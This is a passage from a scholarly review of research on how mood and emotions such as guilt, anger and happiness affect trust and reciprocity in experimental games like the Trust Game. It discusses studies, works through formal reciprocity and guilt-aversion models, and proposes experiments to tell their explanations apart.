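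Rating their feelings may also have changed what people felt, as questions about feelings did in the repeated game that Kugler and colleagues studied. Everyone at Chapman filled in the survey, so there was no comparison group that went straight to the second game.

Physical measures don't require asking players how they feel. In *Trust and Uncertainty in Strategic Interaction*, Jagadale and Vemuri (2025) recorded skin conductance in 16 students while they played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. After an opponent took the money, the students' skin conductance was higher when the game could end at random than when they knew how many turns it would last. But skin conductance measures arousal, which does not distinguish anger from delight or separate a feeling from the event that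 caused it.

A better test would change only the emotion. Dunn and Schweitzer removed the effect of anger on rated trust with a message about the power of film clips. If a researcher could calm some of the let-down investors before the second game without telling them anything about the trustee, any difference in renewed trust between them and the others would be due to the emotion.

### Short-term and long-term gain

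Schniter and Sheremeta base their predictions on the recalibrational theory of emotions. According to this theory, people dealing with someone have the competing goals of getting as much as possible now and building a relationship that will benefit them later. Emotions adjust the balance between these goals after each outcome. In this view, players apply this psychology even to an anonymous partner they will never meet again, because people evolved in conditions where another meeting was usually possible.

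Schniter, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) use guilt as an example in their working paper *Conflicted Emotions Following Trust-based Interaction*. A trustee who keeps the money gains in the short term but loses in the long term. Guilt makes the trustee value immediate gain less, and so give the relationship more weight next time. Other emotions work partly through their effect on the partner. An investor who sees that the trustee is grateful may trust again, and a trustee's visible shame may prevent the investor's anger.

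The published version, Schniter, Sheremeta and Shields (2015), in *Conflicted Emotions Following Trust-Based Interaction*, turns the two goals into numbers between 0 and 1. If the investor starts with e, sends s and receives r, then

investor's short-term success = (e − s + r) ÷ (e + 2s)

trustee's short-term success = (3s − r) ÷ 3s

long-term success for both = (s ÷ e) × (r ÷ s, or 1 if r is larger than s)

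The short-term scores are the share each player got of the most he or she could have had after that transfer. The long-term score is high only if the investor sent a lot and the trustee returned at least as much as the investor had sent. Suppose the investor has $10 and sends $6:

| | Trustee returns $8 | Trustee returns $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's short-term success | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Trustee's short-term success | 0.56 | 0.89 |
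| Long-term success | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The trustee who returns $2 almost fully meets one goal but mostly fails to meet the other. According to the theory, this trustee should feel both content about the money and guilty about the investor.

### Pleasant and unpleasant feelings at once

Many psychologists have treated pleasant and unpleasant feelings as opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other. To test this, Schniter, Sheremeta and Shields had 170 students play an ordinary Trust Game once and then rate the same 20 emotions. Two-thirds reported feeling at least one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion "a little" or more, and a fifth reported feeling both "quite a bit" or more.

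Mixed feelings were strongest after broken trust, when the investor had sent something and the trustee had returned no more than that amount. The researchers scored each player's mixed feelings as the highest level that a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion had both reached. After broken trust, the median score was 2 for investors and 3 for trustees. When the trustee had returned more than the investor sent, the median was 1 for both, meaning that a typical player had no mixed feelings.

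The next table shows the average ratings for the four groups into which the theory sorts the emotions.

| Emotions | Investors, trust broken | Investors, trust honoured | Trustees, trust broken | Trustees, trust honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, contentment, appreciation and similar | 2.22 | 3.65 | 2.19 | 3.91 |
| Pride, feeling believable | 2.32 | 3.13 | 1.96 | 3.66 |
| Anger, frustration, sadness and similar | 1.87 | 1.13 | 2.13 | 1.15 |
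| Guilt, shame, embarrassment | 1.66 | 1.07 | 1.79 | 1.31 |

Oddly, trustees were angrier than investors after broken trust, probably because some of the investors had sent their trustees nothing. These columns cover 51 pairs, but the paper elsewhere reports only 40 in which the investor sent money and got no profit. The other 11 investors must have sent nothing.

This may also explain a confusion in the paper about who felt what. Its theory predicts guilty contentment in trustees who keep the money and angry pride in investors who trusted and lost, but the paper reports guilt with contentment among investors and anger with pride among trustees. An investor who sent little and kept the rest could well feel content and guilty. But the formulas do not account for the pride of an investor who sent a lot and got nothing back, because the long-term score is then zero for both players, however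 trusting the investor was.

The four groups of emotions described the ratings better than a simple division into pleasant and unpleasant, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. This is good evidence against a single scale, but weaker evidence for the theory's account of what emotions are for, because guilt and anger would also form separate groups if they differed only in whom the player blames, which is how Dunn and Schweitzer distinguished them. Schniter and colleagues acknowledge that a study of one game cannot show whether the emotions change later behaviour, so they rely on the correlations from the 229 pairs for that.

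### Happy players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Inducing a mood before a long game avoids the problem of correlation, at least for the mood. Proto, Sgroi and Nazneen did this in *Happiness and Cooperation* (2017) with 490 students at the University of Warwick, using the prisoner's dilemma instead of the Trust Game. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 51 units each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned 22 and the other 63. Defecting always earned a player more in a single round, but two players who kept cooperating both did better over time.

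Before playing, the happy group listened to Mozart while reading 50 cheerful statements about themselves, and the neutral group read facts, such as the route of the Orient Express. A few sessions used film clips instead, and the happy group watched *City Lights*, the Chaplin film from the gift-exchange experiment. The students then played three games of about 11 rounds, with a new partner for each game. Only some of them knew how many rounds there would be. In some sessions, partners could exchange written messages for three minutes before each game.

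Happy players cooperated less than neutral ones in all four versions of the game, and earned less as a result. In one comparison, the difference was 7.2 percentage points (p = 0.02). The two groups did not clearly differ in the first round, except that happy players who had exchanged messages before a game of unknown length seemed to cooperate less. In the last round of games with a known end, happy players had about 60 per cent lower odds of cooperating.

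Proto and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is mood maintenance, which Lount also considered. On this account, cooperating puts a good mood at risk because it may earn only 22, while defecting earns at least 39. The other is that happy people turn inward. Happy players used "I" and negative words more often in their messages. But the cheerful statements were mostly in the first person, which might have prompted players to use "I". The researchers say they found the same pattern with film clips, but their schedule lists no messages in the film sessions, so it is unclear what text they checked.

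In their regressions, happy players in games without messages were less likely than neutral ones to cooperate after a round in which both players had defected. The coefficients also imply that happy players were at least as likely as neutral ones to keep cooperating after a round in which both had cooperated. If so, happy pairs were worse at restoring cooperation once it had broken down, but not much quicker to end it. A small early difference could then grow, which would explain why the effect was hard to see in the first round.

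Everyone in a session had the same mood induction, so happy players always faced other happy players. The experiment cannot show whether one happy person among neutral partners would cooperate less. It also has only 28 sessions, and the main regressions treat the players within a session as independent.

It is uncertain how happy the students were during play. At the end of a session lasting about 90 minutes, they recalled how they had felt after the music, and the two groups differed by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. On the printed scale, the happiest answer has the lowest number. This would make the happy group the less happy one, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

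The result also doesn't carry over directly to investors or trustees, because a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma reflects both trust in the partner and a response to the partner's last move. The Tilburg gift-exchange game separated the two, and happy second players there also did less for generous partners, so the two experiments are at least consistent.

### A partner's face against a partner's conduct

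In a repeated game, investors soon have better evidence about a partner than their own mood or a first impression. Zhou, Hu and Wang (2023), in *Trust or Distrust*, tested how much a partner's expression matters once that evidence exists. Participants, 59 students in one experiment and 116 in another, played 16 rounds with each of four partners and then 16 more with the same four. They thought the partners were real, but a computer controlled the partners' choices. Trustworthy partners returned between one and two times what the investor sent, and untrustworthy ones returned at most half of it.

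Some participants first played without seeing any faces, and then saw each partner with a happy or an angry expression. The table shows the average amount they sent in these later rounds.

| Partner | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, happy face | 7.95 | 8.27 |
| Trustworthy, angry face | 8.01 | 7.80 |
| Untrustworthy, happy face | 1.55 | 1.83 |
| Untrustworthy, angry face | 1.54 | 1.76 |

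Partners' conduct made a difference of about 6 units, and their faces half a unit at most. Faces mattered somewhat more at the start. In the first experiment, other participants saw faces from the first round, with happy faces on trustworthy partners and angry faces on untrustworthy ones. Compared with people who saw no faces, they sent 0.5 to 0.8 units more to the trustworthy partners and about 1 unit less to the untrustworthy ones.

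Investors also adjusted when a partner's behavior changed. In the first experiment, the average amount they sent rose from 1.99 to 8.07 when a partner became trustworthy, and fell from 8.40 to 1.85 when a partner stopped being trustworthy. These are averages over 16 rounds, so they do not show how many rounds investors took to adjust.

The statistical tests treat the rounds almost as if each came from a different person, which makes the small effects of faces look more certain than they are. Participants received gifts for taking part, apparently unrelated to their earnings in the game, so sending money may have cost them nothing. The effect of the partners' conduct is too large for either problem to explain. However, Tortosa and colleagues found that players still trusted happy-looking partners more after repeated experience. Faces may keep some influence when partners' conduct differs less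 sharply than it did here.

Zhou and colleagues varied the emotion the partner displayed but did not manipulate the investor's own mood. An investor can learn that a partner's smile is misleading by comparing it with what the partner returns, but has no similar way to learn that their own gloom is misleading.

### Loneliness, paranoia and what investors heard beforehand

Bellucci, Keramati and colleagues (2025) measured how lonely and paranoid people felt but did not change those feelings, although the title of their study, *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia*, suggests a test of how a state of mind affects investors over many rounds. A phone app asked the 54 participants, 29 of whom had a psychotic disorder, about their feelings up to ten times a day for a week.

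The researchers manipulated what they told participants about their partners. Each participant played 20 rounds with each of three partners, and was told that one was generous and another was stingy, but was told nothing about the third. All three were the same computer program, which always returned at least as much as the investor had sent and became more generous when the investor sent more.

Lonelier and more paranoid participants sent less to partners who returned a lot, though this is only a correlation. In the researchers' mathematical model of the decisions, however, lonelier people were generally more willing to rely on what they expected of a partner. That willingness fell only when people were both lonely and paranoid and the partner had just become more generous.

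When participants changed the amount they sent, they were responding to the partner's most recent behaviour. A change in the partner's returns three rounds earlier had no detectable effect. Yet after 20 rounds, participants still rated the supposedly stingy partner about 1.2 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale than the supposedly generous one, although both had followed the same rules. A false first impression can evidently still affect people's opinions after it has lost most of its influence on how much they send. It is not known whether an induced mood can do the same.

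### How long a low transfer might matter

No study appears to have induced a mood only in investors and then followed them through many rounds with a partner who could respond. In Zürich, the threat of shock lowered the amount sent by 1.1 francs, but those investors did not learn their returns until the end. How much money such a drop costs in a longer relationship depends on what happens in later rounds.

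As pure arithmetic, and not as data, suppose that an investor's first transfer is 1.1 francs lower than usual. If the drop halves in every round, the total shortfall is

1.1 + 0.55 + 0.275 + … ≈ 2.2 francs

If it persists for ten rounds, the shortfall is 10 × 1.1 = 11 francs, five times as much. The experimenter triples each transfer, so every franc the investor holds back costs the pair two francs. The joint loss is therefore about 4.4 francs in the first case and 22 in the second.

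Which case is closer to the truth could depend on several things. The mood may fade, as it did in Tilburg by the end of the game. The partner's conduct may override the mood's effect, as it overrode the effect of the faces. The low transfer may provoke a low return, which leads to another low transfer, and this pattern may continue after the mood has gone. The investor may also repeat the first choice out of habit, as Andrade and Ariely's students seem to have done.

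The strength of a decline depends on both players. Let p be how much less the trustee returns for each franc less that the investor sends, and q how much less the investor sends in the next round for each franc less returned. Then

next drop = p × q × this drop

If p and q are both 0.7, each drop is about half the one before. If p is 1.11, the slope Cox found in the 1995 social-history treatment, a q of 0.9 keeps the drop at its original size, and a higher q makes it grow.

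Berman, Plante and Roy (2024) provide some evidence about q in *It takes two*. They paired 248 adolescents from schools in and around Montreal with anonymous classmates for ten rounds of the Trust Game. The investor received 20 units in each round. For each extra percentage point of the tripled money that the trustee returned, the investor sent about 0.06 units more in the next round. After a transfer of 10 units, the trustee holds 30, so one percentage point is 0.3 units and q is roughly 0.06 ÷ 0.3 = 0.2. By this estimate, a low transfer would do little lasting damage.

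The estimate is rough because the published range for the 0.06 runs from 0.04 to 0.19, which puts q between about 0.1 and 0.6. It is also a correlation, since the experimenters did not assign the returns. The study did not induce moods, and a gloomy investor might react more strongly to a poor return than a cheerful one would. If the Warwick result is a guide, mood can affect both how a pair begins and how well it recovers.

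Berman and colleagues also found that transfers changed a good deal for reasons other than mood. Investors sent more and more over the first half of the game, then less as the end approached and trustees began to keep more. Researchers who followed only sad investors could easily mistake this ordinary decline for an effect of sadness.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would show a sad or a neutral film to investors only, without telling trustees which film their partner had seen. Investors would then play ten rounds under one of three conditions. Some would learn nothing about their returns until the end. Others would play against a recorded partner who returned a fixed number of francs for each franc sent. The rest would play against a live trustee. The experimenter could truthfully tell all investors what kind of partner they had.

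Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the gap between sad and neutral investors:

| Explanation | No news of returns | Recorded partner | Live partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mood fades by itself | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap closes |
| The partner's conduct overrides the mood | Gap lasts | Gap closes | Gap closes |
| Low transfers start a decline | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap lasts or grows |
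| The mood or a habit persists | Gap lasts | Gap lasts | Gap lasts |

The recorded partner is important because its replies cannot change in response to a low transfer. If the gap closed with recorded partners but lasted with live ones, the live trustees' replies would be sustaining it. To tell a lasting mood from a habit, some investors could wait ten minutes between the film and the first round. The wait would weaken a mood but not a habit, since a habit could not form before the first decision.

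Experimenters could also test the decline in a separate group of pairs who watch no film. In one early round, chosen at random, the experimenters would limit the investor to a small transfer. Trustees would know only that limits sometimes applied, so most would probably blame the investor at least in part. If later transfers in these pairs stayed lower than in pairs without a limit, that would show that one low transfer is enough to cause a decline.

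Asking investors about their mood in every round might change it. The experimenter could instead ask a different few investors after each round and leave their later decisions out of the analysis.

If investors differ as much as they did in Zürich, such an experiment would need about 330 investors in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 francs. If investors first played some rounds with a different partner before the film, the researcher could compare each person's later transfers with their earlier ones. About 45 investors per group would then be enough if the correlation were as high as the 0.93 in Zürich. But that correlation came from averages of 21 decisions under each condition, and a few practice rounds would predict later transfers less well. Showing that the gap closes faster in one condition than in another would require even more people.

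## What reciprocity theory can and cannot explain

Economists have several formal models of why a trustee returns money to a stranger. Each gives the trustee a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and assumes that the trustee chooses the outcome with the highest score. In these models, a mood can change the amount returned only by changing a parameter in the formula or something the trustee believes. The models have different parameters, so they differ in how a mood could change the return schedule. Below, x is the amount sent and y is the amount returned.

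### Caring about the partner's money, or about the gap

The simplest model of altruism is

score = own money + a × partner's money

where a has the same meaning as in the formula for the investor's decision. Returning a dollar costs the trustee 1 and is worth a. A trustee with a below 1 therefore returns nothing, and one with a above 1 returns everything. A mood that raised a from 0.2 to 0.5 would change nothing. Many real trustees return something in between. A model can allow for this by making an extra dollar worth less to someone who already has more, as the sports bar researchers did.

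Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2006), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, set out a well-known model of inequality that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For a trustee who has more than the investor, the score is

score = own money − β × (own money − partner's money)

where β measures how much the trustee dislikes being ahead. If both players start with $10, each dollar returned closes the gap between them by two dollars. A trustee with β above ½ returns 2x, which makes the players equal, and a trustee with β below ½ returns nothing.

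In this model, a mood matters only if it moves people across the ½ mark. For each dollar sent, the average return in a group rises by two dollars times the share of trustees above ½. The slope of 69 cents that Cox fitted to the 1995 data would require about 35 per cent of trustees to be above that mark. A mood could make the average schedule steeper or flatter by changing this share, but it could not make trustees generous after a transfer of zero, because the players then already have equal amounts.

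Both models score only the final amounts, but there is good evidence that people care about more than that. Cox and his co-authors reanalysed an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which a proposer chose between two ways of dividing 10 units. The responder could accept the division or reject it, which left both players with nothing. When the proposer offered 2 and kept 8, 20 of 45 responders rejected the offer if the alternative had been an equal split, but only 4 of 45 did if the alternative had been to keep all 10. The responders faced the same amounts in both cases, so they must have cared about what the proposer could have done instead. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) presents a model that includes concern for both outcomes and the intentions behind them.

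### Repaying kindness

Matthew Rabin proposed the first formal model of repaying kindness in 1993. In his model, whether an action is kind depends on what the person expected it to do. An investor who sends $10, which is tripled to $30, means to give the trustee all $30 if she expects nothing back, but only $5 if she expects $25 back. A trustee who wants to repay kindness therefore has to guess what the investor expected.

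Rabin's model treats players as if they chose at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, point out that this produces odd results when one player moves first. In a game where two players choose in turn whether to cooperate or defect, the model allows a second player who always cooperates, even after a defection. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prevent this by assuming that players revise their view of a partner's kindness after each move and treat that move as deliberate.

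They define a player's kindness as the amount the player means to give the partner, minus a norm. The norm is the midpoint between the most and the least that the player could have given, leaving out wasteful options. The trustee's score is then

score = own money + Y × (trustee's kindness to investor) × (investor's kindness, as the trustee sees it)

where Y is the trustee's reciprocity weight. The product is positive when both kindness terms are positive or both are negative, so the trustee gains by treating a kind investor well and an unkind one badly.

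### A worked return schedule

The calculation below applies these definitions to the Trust Game, using values of Y invented for illustration. The investor starts with $10 and the trustee with nothing.

After a transfer of x, the trustee can leave the investor with anything from 10 − x to 10 + 2x. The midpoint is 10 + 0.5x, and a return of y leaves the investor with 10 − x + y. Subtracting the first from the second gives

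trustee's kindness = y − 1.5x

The trustee's view of the investor depends on ŷ(x), the amount she thinks the investor expected back. The investor meant her to keep 3x − ŷ(x). To find the norm, let M be the most that any transfer would have let her keep. The least is zero, when the investor sends nothing, so the norm is M ÷ 2 and

investor's kindness = 3x − ŷ(x) − M ÷ 2

Returning one more dollar costs the trustee 1 and adds Y × (investor's kindness) to her score. If that product is above 1 she returns everything, and if it is below 1 she returns nothing. In equilibrium, where everyone's expectations are correct, neither extreme can follow a large transfer. An investor who expected everything back would not have been kind, and one who expected nothing back would have been very kind. The only consistent answer is the return at which the product equals exactly 1:

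3x − y − M ÷ 2 = 1 ÷ Y

The trustee then keeps 1/Y + M/2 after every transfer large enough to allow it. This is also the most she ever keeps, so M = 1/Y + M/2, which gives M = 2/Y. The norm is therefore 1/Y, and the schedule is

y(x) = max(0, 3x − 2/Y)

The trustee keeps the first 2/Y dollars and returns the rest, provided Y is at least 1/15. Below that value, 2/Y exceeds the most she could receive, $30, so she never returns anything.

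| Amount sent | Returned, Y = 0.1 | Returned, Y = 0.125 | Returned, Y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0 | $0 | $2 |
| $6 | $0 | $2 | $8 |
| $8 | $4 | $8 | $14 |
| $10 | $10 | $14 | $20 |

To check one entry, suppose Y = 0.125 and the investor sends $10. The investor expects $14 back and so intends the trustee to keep $16. The norm is $8, so the investor's kindness is 16 − 8 = 8, and multiplying it by Y gives 1. The trustee's score is then 15 whether she returns $0, $14 or $30.

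That indifference is a peculiar feature of the model. The trustee returns $14 only because the model requires expectations to be correct, not because she prefers that amount. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger interpret such cases as descriptions of a population. Under that interpretation, 47 per cent of trustees might return all $30 and the rest nothing, for an average of about $14. The schedule is best understood as an average over people, not a rule that each trustee follows.

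A selfish investor who sends $10 finishes with 30 − 2/Y dollars, which is more than the original $10 only if Y is above 0.1. In that case the investor does best to send everything, because each dollar sent above the threshold returns $3.

### How well the schedule fits

The slope of 3 above the threshold is much steeper than any in the data, where Cox's fitted slopes were 0.69 and 1.11. Part of the difference comes from fitting a straight line to a schedule with a flat section, and part may come from trustees having different reciprocity weights (Y). If investors do not know which kind of trustee they face, the average slope depends on how Y varies across trustees and need not be 3.

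Y also depends on the unit of money, because the reciprocity term multiplies two amounts of money. With a starting sum of E dollars, sending is profitable if Y is above 1/E, so a trustee too selfish to trust with $10 could be worth trusting with $100. Rabin instead measures kindness on a scale with fixed limits, so money outweighs reciprocity once the stakes are high enough. Neither version fits well with Cox and Deck's finding that reciprocity did not depend on the level of payoffs.

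Reciprocity theory's predictions also depend on how it treats wasteful options. Rabin leaves out any option that, given what the player expects, is worse for someone and better for nobody. With Y = 0.125, sending $10 leaves the investor with $14 and the trustee with $16, and no smaller transfer would leave either of them with more. Sending $10 is therefore the only option that counts under Rabin's rule. Since no less kind option counts, sending $10 shows no kindness, and the trustee returns nothing. The critics Isoni and Sugden conclude that reciprocity cannot support trust that benefits both players, and they call this the "Paradox of Trust".

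Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, reply that an employer who pays generously is still kind even if the employer expects to profit. They exclude an option only if it is wasteful whatever the partner does, so they do not exclude sending nothing, because the trustee might keep everything. They accepted another of the critics' objections and revised their definition, but the revision leaves the schedule above unchanged. Their reply is persuasive as a description of how people talk about kindness. Experiments are needed to test whether trustees see a profitable transfer as kind, and a trustee's mood could affect whether they do.

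Direct tests of the theory need to measure players' beliefs as well as their actions. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* reports such a test, using a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. Second movers behaved in line with the theory. About 80 per cent of first movers chose what was best for them in money, in reciprocity or in both, and nearly all the others were kinder than the theory predicts. The experiment did not use the Trust Game, where second movers have many more options.

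### What a change in the reciprocity weight can do

If a mood changes only Y, it moves the threshold, 2 ÷ (3Y), and shifts the schedule above it up or down, but the slope there stays at 3. Schedules with different values of Y never cross, because the trustee with the higher Y returns at least as much after every transfer. A mood that made people return more after small transfers and less after large ones would therefore have to change something besides Y.

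A fitted straight line can make a less reciprocal trustee look more generous at small transfers. Suppose a researcher fits a line to the returns for every whole-dollar transfer from $0 to $10. For the less reciprocal trustee (Y = 0.1), the line has an intercept of −2.2 and a slope of 0.84. For the more reciprocal one (Y = 0.125), the intercept is −3.2 and the slope is 1.36. The lines cross at about $1.90, although the schedules themselves do not, because each line also has to fit the flat section of its schedule.

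This resembles what Kirchsteiger and colleagues found for happy players in the gift-exchange game, where the regression line had a higher intercept and a flatter slope. A lower reciprocity weight alone could explain why those players made less effort after large transfers, but not any extra effort after tiny ones. The comparison is loose because effort in that game does not work like a cash return. Still, the regression alone does not establish that mood changed two separate traits.

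Altruism is also hard to tell apart from reciprocity in the return schedule. If the trustee puts a weight of a on the investor's money as well as having a reciprocity weight, the same derivation gives

y(x) = max(0, 3x − 2(1 − a)/Y)

A trustee with Y = 0.1 and a = 0.2 has the same return schedule as one with Y = 0.125 and no altruism. If a film moved people from the $10 column of the table to the $14 column, we could not tell, even from a complete set of returns, whether it had made them more grateful or more altruistic.

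### A model with an emotional state

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad avoid most of the reasoning about beliefs. In their model, what the investor did puts the trustee into an "emotional state", θ, which is the weight on the investor's money. Gratitude makes θ positive and resentment makes it negative. It depends on the investor's behaviour through

θ = θ₀ + c × r

where θ₀ is the trustee's general benevolence, r is how generous the investor was compared with some neutral action, and c is how strongly the trustee responds. The full model also lets θ depend on status, such as whether a player earned an advantageous role.

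In one version of their utility function, the trustee maximises own money × (partner's money)^θ by leaving the investor with θ dollars for every dollar the trustee has. As an invented example, suppose that both players start with $10, θ₀ is 0.5, and a transfer of $5 counts as neutral, so r = (x − 5) ÷ 10. The table compares trustees who respond weakly and strongly to the investor's behaviour.

| Amount sent | Returned, c = 0.2 | Returned, c = 0.8 |
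|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1.20 | $0 |
| $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $8 | $10.90 | $13.30 |
| $10 | $15.00 | $18.90 |

These schedules cross even though they differ only in c. The weakly responsive trustee resents a mean transfer less and appreciates a generous one less. A good mood that lowered c would therefore make the schedule start higher and rise less steeply, crossing the original at the neutral transfer. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, a change in Y alone cannot produce this crossing. Whether a crossing means that one trait has changed or two therefore depends on which model is right.

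Cox and his co-authors fitted the model to six existing data sets. One came from a game between two imaginary firms, in which the second firm could raise its output to hurt a greedy first firm, at some cost to itself. Second firms produced more than was best for their own profit in 125 of 220 cases and less in only 21. The estimate of c was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.10, which is strong evidence of reciprocity in that game. Most of the reciprocity was negative.

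A trustee in the Trust Game can hurt an investor only by keeping the money, which a selfish trustee does anyway. The game may therefore miss much of the effect of resentment. In the moonlighting game, players can take money as well as give it, and the second player can pay to reduce the first player's earnings. Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj found that second players in this game repaid generosity but did not significantly punish greed, so people do not always act on resentment even when they can.

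The model contains less psychology than readers might expect from the name "emotional state". The researchers inferred θ from people's choices, not from their reported feelings. They also assumed that people differ in θ₀ but not in c, while acknowledging evidence that c varies too. Still, the model shows clearly how a mood might act, either by changing θ₀, which moves the whole schedule, or by changing c, which tilts it.

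### Not wanting to let someone down

Guilt offers a different reason to return money. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, say that a player lets a partner down if the player's choice leaves the partner with less than the partner expected at the start. In their model of "simple guilt", the trustee's score is

score = own money − g × (amount by which the return falls short of what the investor expected)

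where g is the trustee's sensitivity to guilt and the shortfall is never less than zero. With g above 1, the trustee returns exactly what she thinks the investor expected. With g below 1, she returns nothing.

A guilt-averse trustee's returns then rise with the transfer only as much as the investor expects them to. If everyone expects trustees to return half of what they receive, guilt-averse trustees return half, and if everyone expects a flat $3, they return $3 when they can. The model alone does not determine which expectations people will have, but a trustee can narrow them down by assuming that the investor is selfish. A selfish investor who sent $8 must have expected at least $8 back, so a guilt-averse trustee returns at least $8. Her returns therefore rise with the transfer, as they would if she were repaying kindness.

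*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) shows how to tell guilt aversion from reciprocity. When a trustee believes the investor expected more back, guilt aversion makes her return more, but reciprocity makes her return less, because an investor who expected a lot back was being less kind. We can see the effect of expectations by taking the trustee with Y = 0.125 who has received $10 and changing only what she believes the investor expected back from that transfer.

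| Return the investor expected | Value of returning $1, reciprocity | Reciprocal trustee returns | Guilt-averse trustee returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.25 | $30 | $10 |
| $20 | 0.25 | $0 | $20 |

The model's straight-line form produces the extreme returns in the third column, but not the opposite directions. A researcher could see which motive was stronger in each mood by telling some trustees that their investor had high hopes and others that their investor had low hopes. This test has limits because a demand that seems unreasonable may cause annoyance instead of guilt, according to the 2020 survey.

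The model also explains why ratings of guilt can mislead. A trustee who returns money to avoid guilt succeeds, and so reports none. In Schniter and Sheremeta's experiment, trustees who returned more reported less guilt, which is compatible with many of them having returned money to avoid it. Similarly, a task that makes people feel guilty about something in their past need not raise g, which measures how much a trustee would mind feeling guilty about this investor.

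The survey also describes separate models of anger. In these models, frustration is the amount a player expected to earn minus the most the player can still earn, and frustrated players want to hurt whoever is to blame. A trustee who expected a transfer of $10 and receives $2 can now have at most $6 instead of $30, so her frustration is 24. Because frustration in these models comes from events in the game, they do not cover a trustee who arrives already angry about something else. In the version closest to this case, frustrated people blame everyone around them, whatever those people did.

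### Which data identify which parameter

We cannot tell from the average return whether a mood changes the amount trustees return regardless of the transfer or how strongly they respond to its size. Suppose trustees in one mood return $3 plus 50 cents for each dollar sent, and trustees in another return $1.10 for each dollar sent. If investors send $5 on average, both groups return $5.50 on average. But the first group returns $4.00 after a $2 transfer and $7.00 after an $8 transfer, while the second returns $2.20 and $8.80.

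The strategy method solves this part of the problem by revealing the whole schedule. It does not reveal the motive, as the identical schedules for the grateful and the kind trustee show. Each motive needs its own comparison:

| What a mood might change | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Weight on the partner's money (a or θ₀) | Giving in Cox's game C, where the partner made no choice, at several costs of giving |
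| Dislike of being ahead (β) | Giving in game C with different gaps between the players |
| Response to kindness (Y or c) | The return schedule minus giving in game C from the same starting amounts |
| The transfer that counts as neutral | Uninvolved people's views of what a trustee can reasonably expect |
| Sensitivity to guilt (g) | Returns after the same transfer when trustees learn that investors expected more or less |

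The cost of giving matters because a trustee with a weak concern for the partner may give only when giving is cheap. In the simple altruism model, a trustee with a = 0.2 values a dollar for the partner as much as 20 cents of their own. In game C, this trustee gives nothing if each dollar given up provides the partner with one dollar, but gives if it provides more than five.

The neutral transfer is especially easy to confuse with benevolence. In several of their data sets, Cox and his co-authors could not estimate the two separately, because a trustee who is kinder in general makes the same choices as one who expects less of investors. A cheerful trustee could be either. Cox and his co-authors propose asking people, before they know their roles, what a second player can reasonably expect.

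Çıbık's experiment, which included game C, comes closest to providing the data needed. Its results suggest that sadness makes people give more weight to their partner's money. The experiment cannot show whether a mood weakens the response to kindness, because none of the groups showed any reciprocity.

### Whether mood belongs in the utility function

Economists disagree about whether to build mood into these models. Kirchsteiger and colleagues considered letting a person's utility depend on mood and rejected the idea. Their rejection carries some weight because Kirchsteiger helped develop the theory of sequential reciprocity.

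Kirchsteiger and colleagues gave two reasons against adding a mood term to the formula. The first is that it would leave "theory trying to catch up with experimental evidence". Each new finding would lead to a new term, and the formula would never predict anything. They cite the economist Gary Becker, who defended the assumption of stable preferences because it stops researchers from explaining every failed prediction as a change in taste. The second reason is that a mood term gives only an immediate cause, which is that people repaid less because they were happy. Kirchsteiger and colleagues wanted to explain what advantage, biological or cultural, people gained from behaving this way.

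The models above make the first objection look serious. A flatter line for happy players could mean a lower Y, a lower c, or a higher θ₀ combined with a lower c. If the result had gone the other way, the same models could have fit it by changing the same parameters in the opposite direction. A theory of function could do better if it predicted, before the experiment, which moods should make people more careful to repay. The recalibrational theory that Schniter and Sheremeta use has this form, since it derives what guilt should do from the value of keeping a partner.

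However, Kirchsteiger and colleagues did not offer such an explanation for their own result. They ended by calling for a theory that combines the cognitive role of mood with evolutionary selection. The function of incidental moods is also harder to explain than the function of guilt. Guilt towards a partner carries information about that partner, but a mood brought on by a Chaplin film does not, so any effect of the film is probably a by-product of something useful in other situations. By-product explanations are at least as easy to invent after the fact as explanations based on changes in taste.

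Those who model mood directly can answer that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. Even if reciprocity evolved because it helped people keep useful partners, it must work through some mechanism in the trustee's mind, and predicting how many dollars she returns requires describing that mechanism. Battigalli and Dufwenberg add that psychologists' accounts of emotion are rich but informal, and that mathematics can make them clearer. For example, expectations have opposite effects under guilt and reciprocity, which is hard to see until someone writes the two motives down formally.

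A model that includes mood can also make testable predictions. The model by Kessler and colleagues allows a good mood to make money matter either less or more, but in either case donations and offers for a pair of headphones must move in the same direction. A good mood that raised one and lowered the other would contradict the model.

Becker's worry is strongest when researchers infer the change in taste from the same behaviour they want to explain, which is how Cox and his co-authors estimated θ. It is weaker when researchers induce the mood, check it separately, and hold the link between mood and taste fixed. Preferences would then still be stable in the sense needed for prediction, because the same mood would always change the same parameter by the same amount. Researchers could test this by estimating how a mood changes θ₀ and c in one game, then using those estimates to predict returns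 in another game before anyone plays it. None of the mood experiments described so far did this.
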